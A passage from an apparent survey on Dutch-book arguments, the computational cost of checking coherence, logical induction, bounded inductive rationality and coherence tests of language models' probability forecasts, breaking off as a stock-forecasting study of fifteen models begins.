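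The underreacting agent is safe only because the exploiter trades only after the news. If the exploiter can also trade before it, De Bona and Staffel's method works. The exploiter sells the agent a $1 ticket on "good news and red" for $0.30, and a ticket that pays $0.55 on bad news for $0.275. If the news is good, the exploiter buys a $1 ticket on red from the agent for $0.55. The agent loses $0.025 in every outcome.

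Reason and colleagues' measure would detect neither agent's error. The overreacting agent's future beliefs of 80% and 20% average 50%, as do the underreacting agent's 55% and 45%, so D is zero for both. Reason and colleagues' bound covers bets on the colour and bets on the news, but not bets made in advance on a combination of the two, such as "good news and red".

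## Limiting what the exploiter can compute

The linear program that finds the best book against an agent can become too large to solve when the agent prices many tickets. The agent may then have incoherent prices that nobody can exploit. How much this protects the agent depends on how hard the book is to find and on whether the agent or the exploiter has more computing power.

### Inside knowledge and exploitation

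Suppose an agent knows pi to five decimal places, 3.14159, but not the next digit. It will buy or sell ten tickets at $0.10 each, one for each possible value of that digit, and the ticket on the correct value pays $1. The prices add up to $1, so they look coherent. But the sixth decimal digit is 2 in every possible outcome. An exploiter who has computed it buys the ticket on 2 for $0.10 and is certain to collect $1. This is a Dutch book with a single bet, and the agent can avoid it only by pricing the ticket on 2 at $1 and the other nine at $0.

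Savage raised this problem in 1967. Taken literally, his theory requires anyone who bets on a remote digit of pi to compute it first, even if the computation costs more than the prize is worth. He suspected that any attempt to allow for this cost would lead to paradox, but he could not prove it.

The usual ban on exploiters with better information does not exclude this book, because the exploiter who computed the digit has the same evidence as the agent and has only done more computation with it.

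One way to exclude the book is to count an outcome as possible unless the agent has ruled it out. Then 7 would count as a possible value of the digit, and the exploiter's bet might lose. But this would excuse every mistake an agent fails to notice, including the mistake of the agent who paid $0.60 for each rain ticket. *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures* (Miller, 2022) describes a middle position taken by the philosopher Brian Weatherson. On his view, Dutch books count against an agent only where we can expect it to be consistent, so they do not show that it must be certain of every logical truth.

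That leaves open where we should expect an agent to be consistent. Both books depend on reasoning the agent could have done for itself, but in different amounts. The rain book requires one addition, the sixth digit of pi requires a short calculation, and the quadrillionth digit requires a very long one. It seems better to measure how much reasoning a book requires than to classify it as either exploitation or inside knowledge.

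### Scoring uncertainty about mathematics

In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) accept that uncertainty about mathematics is incoherent and propose to score it with their normalised sure loss, which is the sure loss divided by the stake. For a single ticket on a mathematical claim, the score is the gap between the agent's price and what the ticket is certain to pay. The ticket on 2, which is certain to pay $1, scores 0.9 at a price of $0.10 and would score 0.001 at $0.999.

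They prefer this to two other approaches, one of which is to weaken the logic so that the agent's prices have to respect only some logical relations. They object that the gaps in a person's reasoning need not match any weakened logic, and that these proposals lack a theory of how the agent should make decisions.

The other approach uses a device of the statistician I. J. Good, an assistant who hides part of the problem. A point picked at random inside a circle has a 2/π chance of falling within an inscribed square. The assistant draws 10¹⁶ such points and tells the statistician how many fell in a certain region, without revealing that the region is the square. The statistician can then treat the chance as an ordinary unknown quantity, and becomes more than 99.9% sure that it lies between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990. The assistant, who knows that the chance is 2/π, infers that the sixth decimal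 digit of pi is 2. This approach is difficult to use because somebody must work out exactly what to hide.

In Seidenfeld and colleagues' own proposal, the statistician knows that the region is the square. She starts with incoherent beliefs about 2/π and applies Bayes' rule to the draws as though her beliefs were coherent. Under fairly general conditions, her beliefs converge on the true value and her score falls to zero. Bayes' rule also helps an incoherent agent price a new bet. Suppose it prices three exclusive outcomes, one of which must happen, at $0.20, $0.30 and $0.40. Someone then asks for its price on the third outcome against the first, with the bet called off if the second happens. The usual formula gives 0.40/(0.20 + 0.40), or about $0.67, and a bet at this price does not increase the agent's rate of loss.

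The score measures how wrong the agent is, but not how hard its error is to exploit. An agent that prices the correct digit at $0.10 scores 0.9 whether the digit is the sixth or the quadrillionth, although anyone can look up the sixth. The convergence result also doesn't limit how much computation the agent needs.

### Checking coherence is NP-complete

An exploiter can face a hard computation even if it needs only elementary logic. If the tickets concern 300 basic facts, each true or false, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible outcomes, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The linear program has a separate constraint for each outcome.

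Probabilistic satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some probability distribution fits a given list of probabilities. By de Finetti's theorem, this is the same as deciding whether a list of prices is coherent. According to *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019), Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou proved in 1988 that the problem is NP-complete. This means that whenever the answer is yes, there is a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size), and that the problem is at least as hard as any other with this property. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method solves every case of an NP-complete problem.

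If n prices are coherent, some probability distribution over at most n + 1 outcomes always produces them. That distribution is a short proof of coherence, since anyone can check it by adding up. Finding one can be hard. *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) points out that if the agent prices every ticket at $1, the prices are coherent exactly when all the claims can be true together. Deciding whether they can is satisfiability, the classic NP-complete problem.

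When prices are below $1, checking whether they are coherent can be hard even if checking whether the claims are consistent is easy. *Extending Description Logic EL++ with Linear Constraints on the Probability of Axioms* (2019) considers a simple logic in which a computer can quickly check consistency, but checking coherence is NP-complete. If the agent prices every ticket at $0.90, an exploiter may need to know whether 90% of the claims can be true at once, which can be harder than finding out whether all of them can. Separate buying and selling prices do not make the check easier. *Probabilistic and Causal Satisfiability* (2025) describes a result by Fagin and colleagues that covers any combination of linear inequalities between probabilities, and that problem is also NP-complete.

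No known procedure will always tell the agent quickly whether its prices are coherent. The agent can still guarantee coherence by choosing a short list of outcomes, giving each a probability, and calculating every price from those probabilities, but a short list may fit its evidence badly. Coherence is difficult to ensure when the agent instead prices each claim separately, using the evidence for that claim.

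The exploiter is in some ways worse off, because a short proof exists whenever prices are coherent, but the exploiter needs to know that they are incoherent. A book is only a list of stakes, and confirming that it makes a profit in every outcome may mean checking an enormous number of outcomes. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, some Dutch books have no short proof that they are Dutch books, so an exploiter could hold one without being able to tell.

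### Exploiters limited to k bets

An exploiter with limited computing power could search only for Dutch books made up of a few bets. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, considers exploiters that combine at most k bets on claims related by some rule of inference. With two bets, an exploiter can compare the agent's prices for a claim and its negation, or for one claim worded in two ways. With three, it can compare the price of "A and B" with the prices of A and B separately.

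His theorem gives the most that such an exploiter can be sure to win per dollar of total stakes:

ℓₖ(p) = max over S of min over q of maxᵢ |qᵢ − pᵢ|,

where S is a permitted group of at most k claims, q is a coherent list of prices for the claims in S, and i ranges over those claims. In other words, the exploiter checks each small group separately and bets on the one whose prices are furthest from coherence. It finds nothing if and only if every group is coherent by itself, which computer scientists call local consistency. The proof applies the equality between guaranteed profit and distance from coherence to each group in turn.

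The profit never falls as k increases. For any fixed k, the exploiter can do all the checks in polynomial time, although the work grows quickly with k. Among 1,000 claims there are about 166 million groups of three and about 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten. Dragonevskiy acknowledges that the equality between profit and distance, the mathematics of local consistency and the NP-completeness result are older. His claimed contribution is the match between exploiters of different sizes and levels of local consistency, which he uses to define degrees of understanding in language models.

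Repairing small groups benefits the agent even if larger books remain. Suppose the agent moves to the nearest prices that pass all the checks at some level, measuring distance by the sum of squared changes. Dragonevskiy shows that this move improves the agent's Brier score (the sum of the squared gaps between its prices and what the tickets pay) in every possible outcome. This extends Predd and colleagues' result for full coherence.

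Small errors can also add up along a chain of reasoning. Suppose an agent prices a starting claim and each of 20 premises at $1. Each premise, together with the claim before it, entails the next claim, but the agent prices each claim one cent below the last. It ends up pricing the final claim at $0.80, although claims it treats as certain entail it. An exploiter can sell the agent the starting claim and the 20 premises and buy the final claim, for a sure gain of $0.20. An exploiter limited to three bets at a time can gain the same $0.20 by making a one-cent book at each step, though it has to stake $60 in total instead of $22. The limit on the size of a book barely protects this agent, because every step contains an error.

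The number of bets is also a poor measure of computing effort. The book on the digit of pi needs only one bet, however hard the digit is to compute. Checking small groups of claims is quick only if the exploiter already knows which combinations of true and false are possible in each. Dragonevskiy assumes that the claims come with a known logical structure, but for complicated claims, working out that structure may be as hard as the original problem.

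### A ring of tickets

Sometimes an agent's prices are coherent for every small group of bets but not for the whole set. Suppose an odd number n of people sit around a table and each votes yes or no. For each pair of neighbours, a ticket pays $1 if the two voted differently. The agent prices each of the n tickets at $1.

Any n − 1 of the tickets can all pay, since the votes can alternate around the table from one side of the gap left by the missing ticket to the other. A price of $1 for each of these tickets is therefore coherent, and an exploiter limited to n − 1 bets finds no Dutch book. But the n tickets cannot all pay. Going once around the table brings us back to the same person's vote, so the vote must change an even number of times, and n is odd. An exploiter that sells the agent every ticket collects $n and pays out at most $(n − 1), so it wins at least $1, or 1/n per dollar staked.

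No book does better, because there are coherent prices within 1/n of the agent's. If the n outcomes in which exactly one ticket fails are equally likely, every ticket has a probability of 1 − 1/n. With five people, the exploiter earns $0.20 per dollar staked. With 101 people, it earns about a cent per dollar and has to get the agent to accept all 101 bets.

An exploiter that can ask for more prices does not need such a large book. Number five people from 1 to 5 around the table, and suppose the agent also prices a ticket on 1 and 3 voting differently at u, and one on 1 and 4 voting differently at v. Three books with three bets each are now available:

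- The exploiter sells the tickets on 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 1 and 3 for 2 + u. At most two can pay, so it wins at least u.
- It sells the tickets on 1 and 5, 4 and 5, and 1 and 4 for 2 + v, and wins at least v.
- It sells the ticket on 3 and 4 for $1 and buys the tickets on 1 and 3 and on 1 and 4 for u + v. If 3 and 4 voted differently, exactly one of them differs from 1, so the payouts cancel. The exploiter wins at least 1 − u − v.

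These three amounts add up to $1, so at least one of the books guarantees a third of a dollar or more, whatever u and v are. Passing every check on small groups therefore protects the agent only if the exploiter cannot choose which further questions to ask.

### Agents that avoid only recognisable losses

Another approach limits what the agent must be able to recognise. In the usual theory of gambles, an agent must accept every gamble that cannot lose, along with any combination of gambles it already accepts. It is incoherent if this commits it to a gamble that loses in every outcome. But telling which gambles cannot lose can be difficult. Benavoli, Facchini and colleagues (2017), in *Sum-Of-Squares for bounded rationality*, give the example of a gamble that pays

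4x⁴ + 4x³y − 3x²y² + 5y⁴,

where x and y are unknown numbers. This equals (2x² − 2y² + xy)² + (y² + 2xy)², so it is never negative, although few people would notice. Deciding whether a polynomial can be negative is NP-hard in general, but a computer can efficiently check whether it is a sum of squares.

In *Computational Complexity and the Nature of Quantum Mechanics*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2019) give the agent a polynomial-time test for gambles that cannot lose. The agent must accept every gamble that passes. It violates their standard, P-coherence, only if it is committed to a gamble that the test identifies as a sure loss. An agent can be P-coherent and still be committed to a sure loss that the test misses.

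*Bernstein's socks and polynomial-time provable coherence* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2019) gives an example with two coins that may be biased and linked in unknown ways. Let a be the chance that the left coin lands tails and the right coin heads, and b the chance of the reverse. The agent's expected values are 0 for a², 0 for b² and 1/6 for ab, so its expected value for (a − b)² = a² − 2ab + b² is −1/3. No probability distribution allows this, because a square is never negative. An exploiter can ask the agent to promise to pay $0.30 plus (a − b)² dollars once somebody reveals the chances. The agent values this promise at about +$0.03, so it accepts, although it will lose at least $0.30.

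These beliefs are P-coherent because (a − b)² fails the test for nonnegative polynomials. A polynomial passes the test only if it is a sum of products of at most two of the four chances, with no minus signs, and (a − b)² contains −2ab. Allowing products of more chances makes the test's errors smaller but requires a larger linear program. For instance, a² − ab + b² can never be negative, but the simplest version guarantees only that its expected value is at least −0.5. As the test allows longer products, this bound approaches 0.

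Benavoli and colleagues prove that if a P-coherent agent is committed to a sure loss that its test misses, only distributions with some negative probabilities can represent its beliefs. They argue that quantum theory has this structure, and that its paradoxes come from judging a theory with limited computation by the standards of one with unlimited computation.

How well P-coherence measures exploitability depends heavily on the test. P-coherence protects an agent from exploiters that use the same test, but not from every exploiter that works in polynomial time. The agent with the two coins would lose to anybody who knows that squares are never negative, and it would immediately fail the sum-of-squares test.

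### When hardness fails to protect the agent

NP-completeness implies that probably no method is fast for every list of prices, but a particular agent's prices may be easy to check. In the ring, for example, the book needs all n bets, but an exploiter can find it by going around the table marking the votes alternately yes and no, until the contradiction appears at the last ticket. *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* uses probabilistic satisfiability as a building block because programs for solving it already exist.

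The exploiter also needs to find only one Dutch book, while the agent has to keep all its prices consistent. And if the exploiter chooses the questions, it can start with an answer and build the question from it. For example, it could multiply two secret 300-digit primes, show the agent the product, and offer a ticket that pays $1 if the smaller prime ends in 3. The answer follows logically from the product, but the agent would have to factor a 600-digit number to find it, while the exploiter only had to multiply. Dragonevskiy uses the same asymmetry to train language models. A program generates groups of claims and already knows which combinations are possible, so it can calculate the exact profit with little computation. This calculation becomes hard only when the claims come from ordinary text.

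An agent with little computing power can protect itself by refusing bets on questions the other party chose. This protection comes from which trades it accepts and does not depend on whether its prices are coherent.

### Calculation errors and the standing of Dutch books

An agent that can compute coherent prices may still make mistakes. Miller compares these mistakes to Byzantine faults in computer science, in which part of a system produces arbitrary wrong values that the system does not detect. If nothing corrects the fault, the result is a Byzantine failure. The name comes from a 1982 thought experiment by Lamport, Shostak and Pease about generals who must agree on a plan by exchanging messages, although some of them may be traitors. The three researchers proved that the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing despite t traitors only if there are at least 3t + 1 generals in total, unless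 the generals can detect forged messages.

Miller argues against the philosopher David Christensen's view that only a true Dutch book, made against one agent at one time, shows a failure of ideal rationality. If two friends add up a restaurant bill and get different totals, an exploiter who bets with both can guarantee them a joint loss, but Christensen would not call either friend irrational merely because they disagree. He argues that an agent whose beliefs change over time is much like the two friends, so losses from a sequence of bets do not show irrationality either.

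Miller replies that undetected errors can produce all three kinds of loss. Two friends can disagree about a bill because one has skipped a line, and one person can add it up twice and get two totals. If an agent miscalculates its price for a ticket on A but not its price for a ticket on not-A, an exploiter can make a true Dutch book against it. Miller concludes that there is no principled reason to treat avoiding true Dutch books as special. An agent free of such errors would avoid all three kinds of loss, but he does not think this is a reasonable standard for people.

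This shows that a Dutch book may reveal only a slip in arithmetic, but some Dutch books exploit systematic errors. The roulette player gives every number too much weight on every spin, and repeating the calculation would not help him. An exploiter has to find an accidental error before the agent recalculates, whereas it can profit from a systematic one repeatedly.

Miller advises that people should sometimes decline to bet. A couple with a joint bank account and opposing beliefs should not visit a bookmaker together, and somebody who suspects that their judgement is impaired should not visit one either. But an agent that refuses to bet whenever it might have made an error will also turn down some bets that would have made it money.

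## Limiting losses over an endless series of trades

An agent that cannot check all its prices will always have some incoherent ones, so it is unreasonable to require that nobody can ever make a Dutch book against it. A weaker requirement is that it should not keep losing to the same strategy forever. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) makes this requirement exact for an agent that prices mathematical claims and sees new proofs every day.

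### The logical induction criterion

On each day, the agent sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. A computer program must be able to calculate these prices. A ticket on a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, and the agent must be willing to buy or sell any number of tickets at that day's price.

- A deductive process is a program that publishes a finite list of sentences each day and never withdraws any. For example, on day n it could publish every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.
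- A world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is still possible on day n if it makes every published sentence true and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". This is a weak test. A world in which the thousandth digit of pi is both 3 and 7 stays possible until the published sentences rule it out.
- An exploiter has a trading rule for each day, which sets its orders as a function of all prices up to and including that day's. A program must be able to write out the rule for day n in time polynomial in n. The rule must also be continuous, so that a tiny change in prices never causes a jump in the orders.
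- The value of the exploiter's holdings on day n in world w is

Vₙ(w) = Σ xᵢ(φ) · [w(φ) − Pᵢ(φ)],

summed over all days i up to n and all sentences φ. Here xᵢ(φ) is the number of tickets the exploiter bought on day i (negative if it sold), Pᵢ(φ) is the price, and w(φ) is 1 if φ is true in w and 0 if it is false.

The exploiter succeeds if these values, taken over all days and all worlds possible on each day, are bounded below but not above. This means its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount, but its possible gains have no limit. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices against which no polynomial-time exploiter succeeds.

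The continuity requirement deals with sentences about the prices themselves. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its own price today is below $0.50. If an exploiter could buy whenever the price was below $0.50 and sell otherwise, it would trade at every price. A continuous rule that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must do neither at some price in between.

An exploiter can profit even from tickets that never pay out. Suppose arithmetic proves "A or B" but can't settle either one alone. An exploiter that buys ten tickets on A at $0.20 and ten on B at $0.30 spends $5. Once the deductive process publishes "A or B", the tickets are worth at least $10 in every possible world.

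This standard is more lenient than a ban on Dutch books because it counts only unlimited profits made by polynomial-time exploiters. It is stricter in another way, because an exploiter does not need a guaranteed profit, only limited losses and unlimited possible gains.

### When small profits add up

Suppose an exploiter buys one ticket a day on a sentence that the deductive process will publish the next day. It never has more than one ticket awaiting proof, so it never risks more than $1. Its total profit is the sum, over all tickets, of $1 minus the price paid.

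| Price on day n | Profit from 10 tickets | From 100 tickets | From 1 million tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.60 | $4.00 | $40.00 | $400,000 |
| 1 − 1/n | $2.93 | $5.19 | $14.39 |
| 1 − 2⁻ⁿ | just under $1 | just under $1 | just under $1 |

The first two agents fail the criterion, although the second has almost perfect prices after a few months and loses less than $15 in a million days. This exploiter never makes more than $1 from the third agent. So for sentences like these, a logical inductor's prices must approach $1 quickly enough that the total shortfall is finite.

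The criterion is easier to meet when proofs are slow. If the proof of day n's sentence arrives only on day 2n, an exploiter that holds one ticket at a time can buy only on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. If the shortfall on day n is $1/n, the exploiter earns less than $2 in total. Holding a ticket for every unproved sentence would earn more, but would put an ever larger sum at risk. A constant shortfall of $0.40 still produces unlimited profit, but only about $8 in the first million days.

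### How the algorithm finds its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can produce a logical inductor for any deductive process. Their algorithm has four steps.

1. It lists the exploiters. Each entry pairs a program with a polynomial, which limits how long the program may run. Every polynomial-time exploiter appears somewhere on the list, and number k starts trading on day k.
2. It caps their budgets. For each exploiter and each whole number b, it makes a copy that scales down its orders whenever they could take its losses beyond b dollars in a world that is still possible.
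3. It combines the copies into one large exploiter, multiplying the orders of number k with budget b by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. These weights shrink so fast that all the copies together can never lose more than $2.
4. It looks for prices at which the combined exploiter can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whichever sentences are true. Over all days, the combined gain is then less than $1.

The fourth step uses Brouwer's fixed point theorem, by which any continuous map from a cube to itself leaves at least one point where it is. The map here takes a list of ticket prices and raises each price by the number of tickets the combined exploiter would buy, or lowers it by the number it would sell, but never above $1 or below $0. Some list of prices therefore stays the same. At those prices the exploiter buys only tickets that cost $1 and sells only tickets that cost $0, and it can't profit from either. The computer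 searches by brute force for prices close enough to these, so it has to allow a gain of 2⁻ⁿ.

The proof implies a limit on what each exploiter can win. The combined exploiter gains less than $1, and the other copies lose at most $2 between them, so the weighted gain of any one copy is less than $3. Removing the weight gives a limit of

3 · 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars

for exploiter number k with budget b. This holds on every day, not just in the long run. Number 10 with a budget of $1 can never win more than $6,144. For number 100, the limit is about 7.6 × 10³⁰ dollars, which offers no practical protection. The order of the list is arbitrary, so the algorithm's designer can protect the agent best against the strategies that seem most dangerous by putting them first.

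### What the criterion guarantees and what it permits

A logical inductor's price for each sentence converges. If a price kept falling below $0.40 and rising above $0.60, an exploiter could buy a ticket at the low price, sell it at the high one, and gain at least $0.20 each time without ever holding more than one ticket. The limiting prices are also coherent.

The agent can learn patterns before it sees the proofs. If a polynomial-time program writes out one theorem a day, the agent's price for the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, even if the deductive process takes far longer to publish the proof. If remote digits of pi are unpredictable to anyone with the agent's computing power, the agent learns to charge about $0.10 for a ticket on each possible value of such a digit.

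The logical induction criterion does not limit early losses, and an agent can satisfy it despite accepting any finite number of Dutch books. Garrabrant and colleagues show that changing an agent's prices on finitely many days does not affect whether it is a logical inductor. A logical inductor could therefore sell a million tickets on "1 + 1 = 2" for $0.50 each on the first day and lose $500,000, or make the same mistake every day for a thousand years.

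The criterion also considers each strategy separately, so exploiters with different programs could each take a limited sum in turn. The total could grow forever as long as no single polynomial-time strategy can reproduce all their trades.

We also can't calculate in general how long an agent will take to improve. Suppose a program could take any theorem and any threshold below $1, and compute a deadline after which the theorem's price would stay above that threshold. We could then find out whether any given sentence is provable by searching for a proof while watching the sentence's price. A logical inductor's price for an unprovable sentence settles below $1, so it would eventually be below one of the thresholds after the deadline for that threshold, which would show that no proof exists. But no program can decide for every sentence of arithmetic whether it is provable, so no program can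 compute these deadlines.

### Objections about computing cost

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical. It finds prices by brute force, and its users cannot direct it to work on the question they care about. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) objects that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for a given task.

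One reply is that Garrabrant and colleagues meant the theory as an ideal that practical methods could approximate. Its definition also works with other limits on computing time. For example, an agent protected only from exploiters that run in linear time needs less computation to set its prices. They left open whether a scaled-down version would work well in practice. Their result shows that a computable agent can meet the criterion, but gives no reason to think that an agent built in some other way does.

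### Objections about convergence

Strangely, the prices a logical inductor settles on do not themselves meet the criterion. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* proves that prices that never change cannot meet it. The argument uses a series of lists of sentences. List m has 2ᵐ sentences, exactly one of which is true, but no proof will ever settle which. The prices in list m must add up to $1, so at least one ticket costs no more than 2⁻ᵐ dollars. An exploiter works through the lists, each day selling the previous day's tickets for what it paid and spending $1 on a different ticket. It never risks more than $1, but when it reaches the cheapest ticket in list m, it holds at least 2ᵐ of them, worth at least 2ᵐ dollars in some possible world. This value grows without limit as the exploiter moves through the lists.

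This exploiter has no Dutch book, since the fixed prices are coherent. It swaps one fair long-shot bet for another and usually makes no profit. This still counts as exploitation because the criterion is based on what happens in the best possible world.

The post suggests two ways to weaken the criterion. One is to ignore gains that occur only in a set of worlds with zero probability. The other is to require that the exploiter's wealth grow without limit and stay high, rather than occasionally jump and fall back. A reply in the comments sketches a way to get around the second requirement. The exploiter buys one ticket on each of a series of longer and longer conjunctions, "A", "A and B", "A and B and C" and so on, chosen so that the nth ticket costs at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars. The tickets cost at most $1 in total, and if all the sentences are true, their value grows forever. The prices imply that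 this outcome has zero probability, so the first proposal would still exclude it. The first proposal seems better for judging exploitability, because an agent loses little by ignoring an outcome to which it coherently assigns zero probability.

Averaging can also create a weakness. *The set of logical inductors is not convex* shows that an average of two logical inductors need not be a logical inductor, even though an average of two coherent sets of prices is always coherent. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when the first agent's price for it today is below $0.50. The first agent learns to price such sentences very close to $0.50. A second agent, built to resist exploiters with more computing time, can work out the first agent's exact price, so it prices the sentence near $0 or $1. The average is then near $0.25 or $0.75. An exploiter can tell from the average whether the sentence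 is true, so it buys at $0.75 or sells at $0.25. It gains about $0.25 each time and can do this again and again.

### Hypotheses that compete by promising rewards

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea directly to what an agent should choose, which prices for sentences do not determine. In each round, the agent picks one option from a finite list, estimates its reward in advance, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option in each round and promises a particular reward for taking it.

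The agent's estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. It must also have a reason to reject any hypothesis that keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent itself estimates. For this, the agent has to test the hypothesis repeatedly by following its recommendation, and the rewards in those tests must fall short of the predictions by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a certain 0.45 and a bet that pays the value of a remote binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1. One hypothesis recommends the certain option and promises 0.45. That option always pays the promised amount, so the agent can't keep rejecting the hypothesis and must eventually estimate at least 0.45. Another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, the bet pays 0.5 on average in the tests, which is more than this hypothesis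 promised. The same is true of hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. The agent's estimate must therefore approach at least 0.5, and since the agent may not overestimate, it must actually earn that much, which it can do only by taking the bet almost every time.

The same reasoning protects the agent from losing its money to an exploiter. If each round has an option that guarantees a minimum reward, and an efficient program can identify both the option and the minimum, the agent's average reward will eventually be at least the average of those minimums. This holds even if the exploiter can predict the agent. In one example, the agent chooses between a guaranteed 0.5 and an option that pays 1 only if the exploiter predicted that the agent would refuse it. The agent gets nothing whenever it takes the second option, so it learns to take the 0.5.

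But the guarantee covers only averages, so it is weaker than the logical induction criterion. An exploiter that takes 0.4 from the agent in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on takes 400 in the first million rounds, and its total gain grows without limit. The agent still meets Oesterheld and colleagues' standard, because its average loss approaches zero. A logical inductor could not lose unlimited amounts to one polynomial-time exploiter whose risk was limited.

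### Guarantees after a finite number of rounds

Oesterheld and colleagues build an agent that meets their standard by holding an auction among the hypotheses in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or its current wealth if that is smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much loses wealth and influence. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so that the agent eventually tests it again. For example, hypothesis i could receive 1/(n · i²) in round n.

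The agent's total overestimation after T rounds is at most the total allowance given out. In this example, the total allowance is about 1.64 · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T), which is less than 24 after a million rounds.

We can also calculate how long the agent may take to trust a reliable hypothesis. A hypothesis that always keeps its promises never loses wealth when it wins an auction, so its wealth is at least the total allowance it has received. Once this allowance reaches 1, the hypothesis can always bid its full promise. This takes at most one round for the first hypothesis on the list, 31 for the second, 4,550 for the third and about 40 billion for the fifth. If the third hypothesis identifies a safe option, the agent's total reward over a million rounds can fall short of the guaranteed amount by at most 4,550 + 24, or less than 0.005 per round. If the fifth hypothesis identifies it instead,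 there is no useful guarantee over a million rounds.

Recent finite-time results cover narrower problems. *Cover meets Robbins while Betting on Bounded Data* (2026) gives explicit limits on regret for a bettor betting on a series of numbers within a fixed range. Regret is how far the logarithm of the bettor's wealth falls behind that of the best fixed betting strategy in hindsight. After n bets, it grows roughly like ln n at worst, and like ln ln n on almost every sequence of the kind of random data the paper considers. This helps to estimate how quickly an exploiter could profit from an agent's persistent error if the exploiter didn't know the error in advance.

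*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) studies a predictor that can consult a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The predictor's total expected error exceeds that of a suitable comparison model by at most a constant, however many predictions it makes, just as the total shortfall is finite for the agent whose prices fall short by 2⁻ⁿ. No ordinary computer has such an oracle, and neither result limits how long a logical inductor takes to correct its prices.

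### Agents that do not maximise expected utility

The logical induction criterion requires the agent to buy and sell at the same price, so it does not directly apply to an agent whose buying and selling prices differ. Such an agent can still set its prices around those of a logical inductor. If it buys at $0.10 below the inductor's price and sells at $0.10 above it, an exploiter gets a worse deal on every trade than it would from the inductor, so any strategy that succeeded against the agent would also succeed against the inductor. But an agent that buys only at $0 and sells only at $1 is also safe, whatever it has learned, so avoiding exploitation is no longer evidence of good reasoning once an agent may quote two prices.

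The standard proposed by Oesterheld and colleagues favours maximising expected reward, though it does not require the agent to maximise expected utility. If one option in each round is a lottery with a known average reward and independent draws, the agent must eventually earn at least that average. Suppose each round offers either a certain $0.40 or a ticket with an even chance of $1. The risk-weighted agent described earlier, with r(p) = p², values the ticket at $0.25 and takes the $0.40 every time. It fails the standard because it could have averaged $0.50, although it has only forgone a gain and nobody has exploited it.

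The risk-weighted agent fails partly because it judges each round separately. Over 1,000 rounds, the tickets would almost certainly pay close to $500 in total. If the agent valued the whole series at once, the tickets would be worth about $491 to it and the certain payments $400, so it would choose the tickets. An agent that faces the choice only once has no such reason to switch to the tickets, and a standard based on long-run averages does not apply to it.

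The standard also applies only to the reward in the current round. Suppose an exploiter offers the agent 0.6 now instead of 0.5, in exchange for reducing every later reward from 0.5 to 0.1. An agent that accepts still does as well as it can in each round, given the options it then has, so it meets the standard while losing 0.4 in every later round. To rule this out, a theory would have to evaluate whole policies, as infra-Bayesianism does, instead of one choice at a time.

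## Tests on language models and people

A guarantee about endless trading does not show how much an existing agent could lose in the short term. To find out, researchers have to collect the agent's prices and look for a Dutch book. Most recent tests of this kind use large language models, programs that learn to predict text and can answer questions. They are convenient to test because a researcher can ask a model thousands of questions, each in a new session so that it cannot see its earlier answers.

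Researchers treat a language model's stated probabilities as prices and calculate what an exploiter could hypothetically win. Andrews and Sarkar, who ran the largest of these tests, point out that nobody can trade on the forecasts they collected.

### Procedure and pitfalls

The usual test has four steps.

1. Choose a group of events with known logical relations, such as a stock's return falling in various ranges.
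2. Ask the model for the probability of each event in a separate session.
3. Treat the answers as prices at which the model would both buy and sell, and solve the linear program for the best book.
4. Repeat with other groups of events and average the profits.

The researcher doesn't need to know which events happened, so the test also works for events years away. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) used an earlier version. For example, if a model gives both main parties a 60% chance of winning the 2024 US presidential election, an exploiter can sell it a $1 ticket on each party for a total of $1.20 and pay out at most $1. They checked selected relations between forecasts, whereas the linear program checks every relation among the chosen events.

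Rounding can distort the result by creating a small Dutch book even when the model's underlying probabilities are coherent. If the model rounds to four decimal places, an exploiter can win at most $0.00005 per dollar of total stakes, but if it rounds to the nearest 5%, the limit is $0.025. Models also choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers, and a researcher has to repeat questions to find out how much this affects the result. It may also be too much to expect a model to be coherent across different roles. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, suggests giving the model one role, such as weather forecaster, for the whole group of questions.

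Some researchers read a model's probability for a claim from its scores for the next word, for example how strongly it favours "true" over "false", instead of asking it for a number. These scores may not measure belief. A model that treats a claim as 60% likely could sensibly answer "true" every time, and its score for "true" would then be close to 100%. Technical errors are also easy to miss. In one of Dragonevskiy's runs, the program confused an answer option with the beginning of the Russian word for "true", which reversed the model's answers, and he had to discard the run.

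### Fifteen models forecasting stock returns

In a study published in September 2026, Andrews and Sarkar drew 100 pairs of a stock and a date between August and December 2025. They gave each model the stock's previous 60 daily returns without naming the company. They divided the next day's return into four ranges and asked about every event these ranges can form except the impossible one and the certain one, 14 in all.

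The 15 models were:

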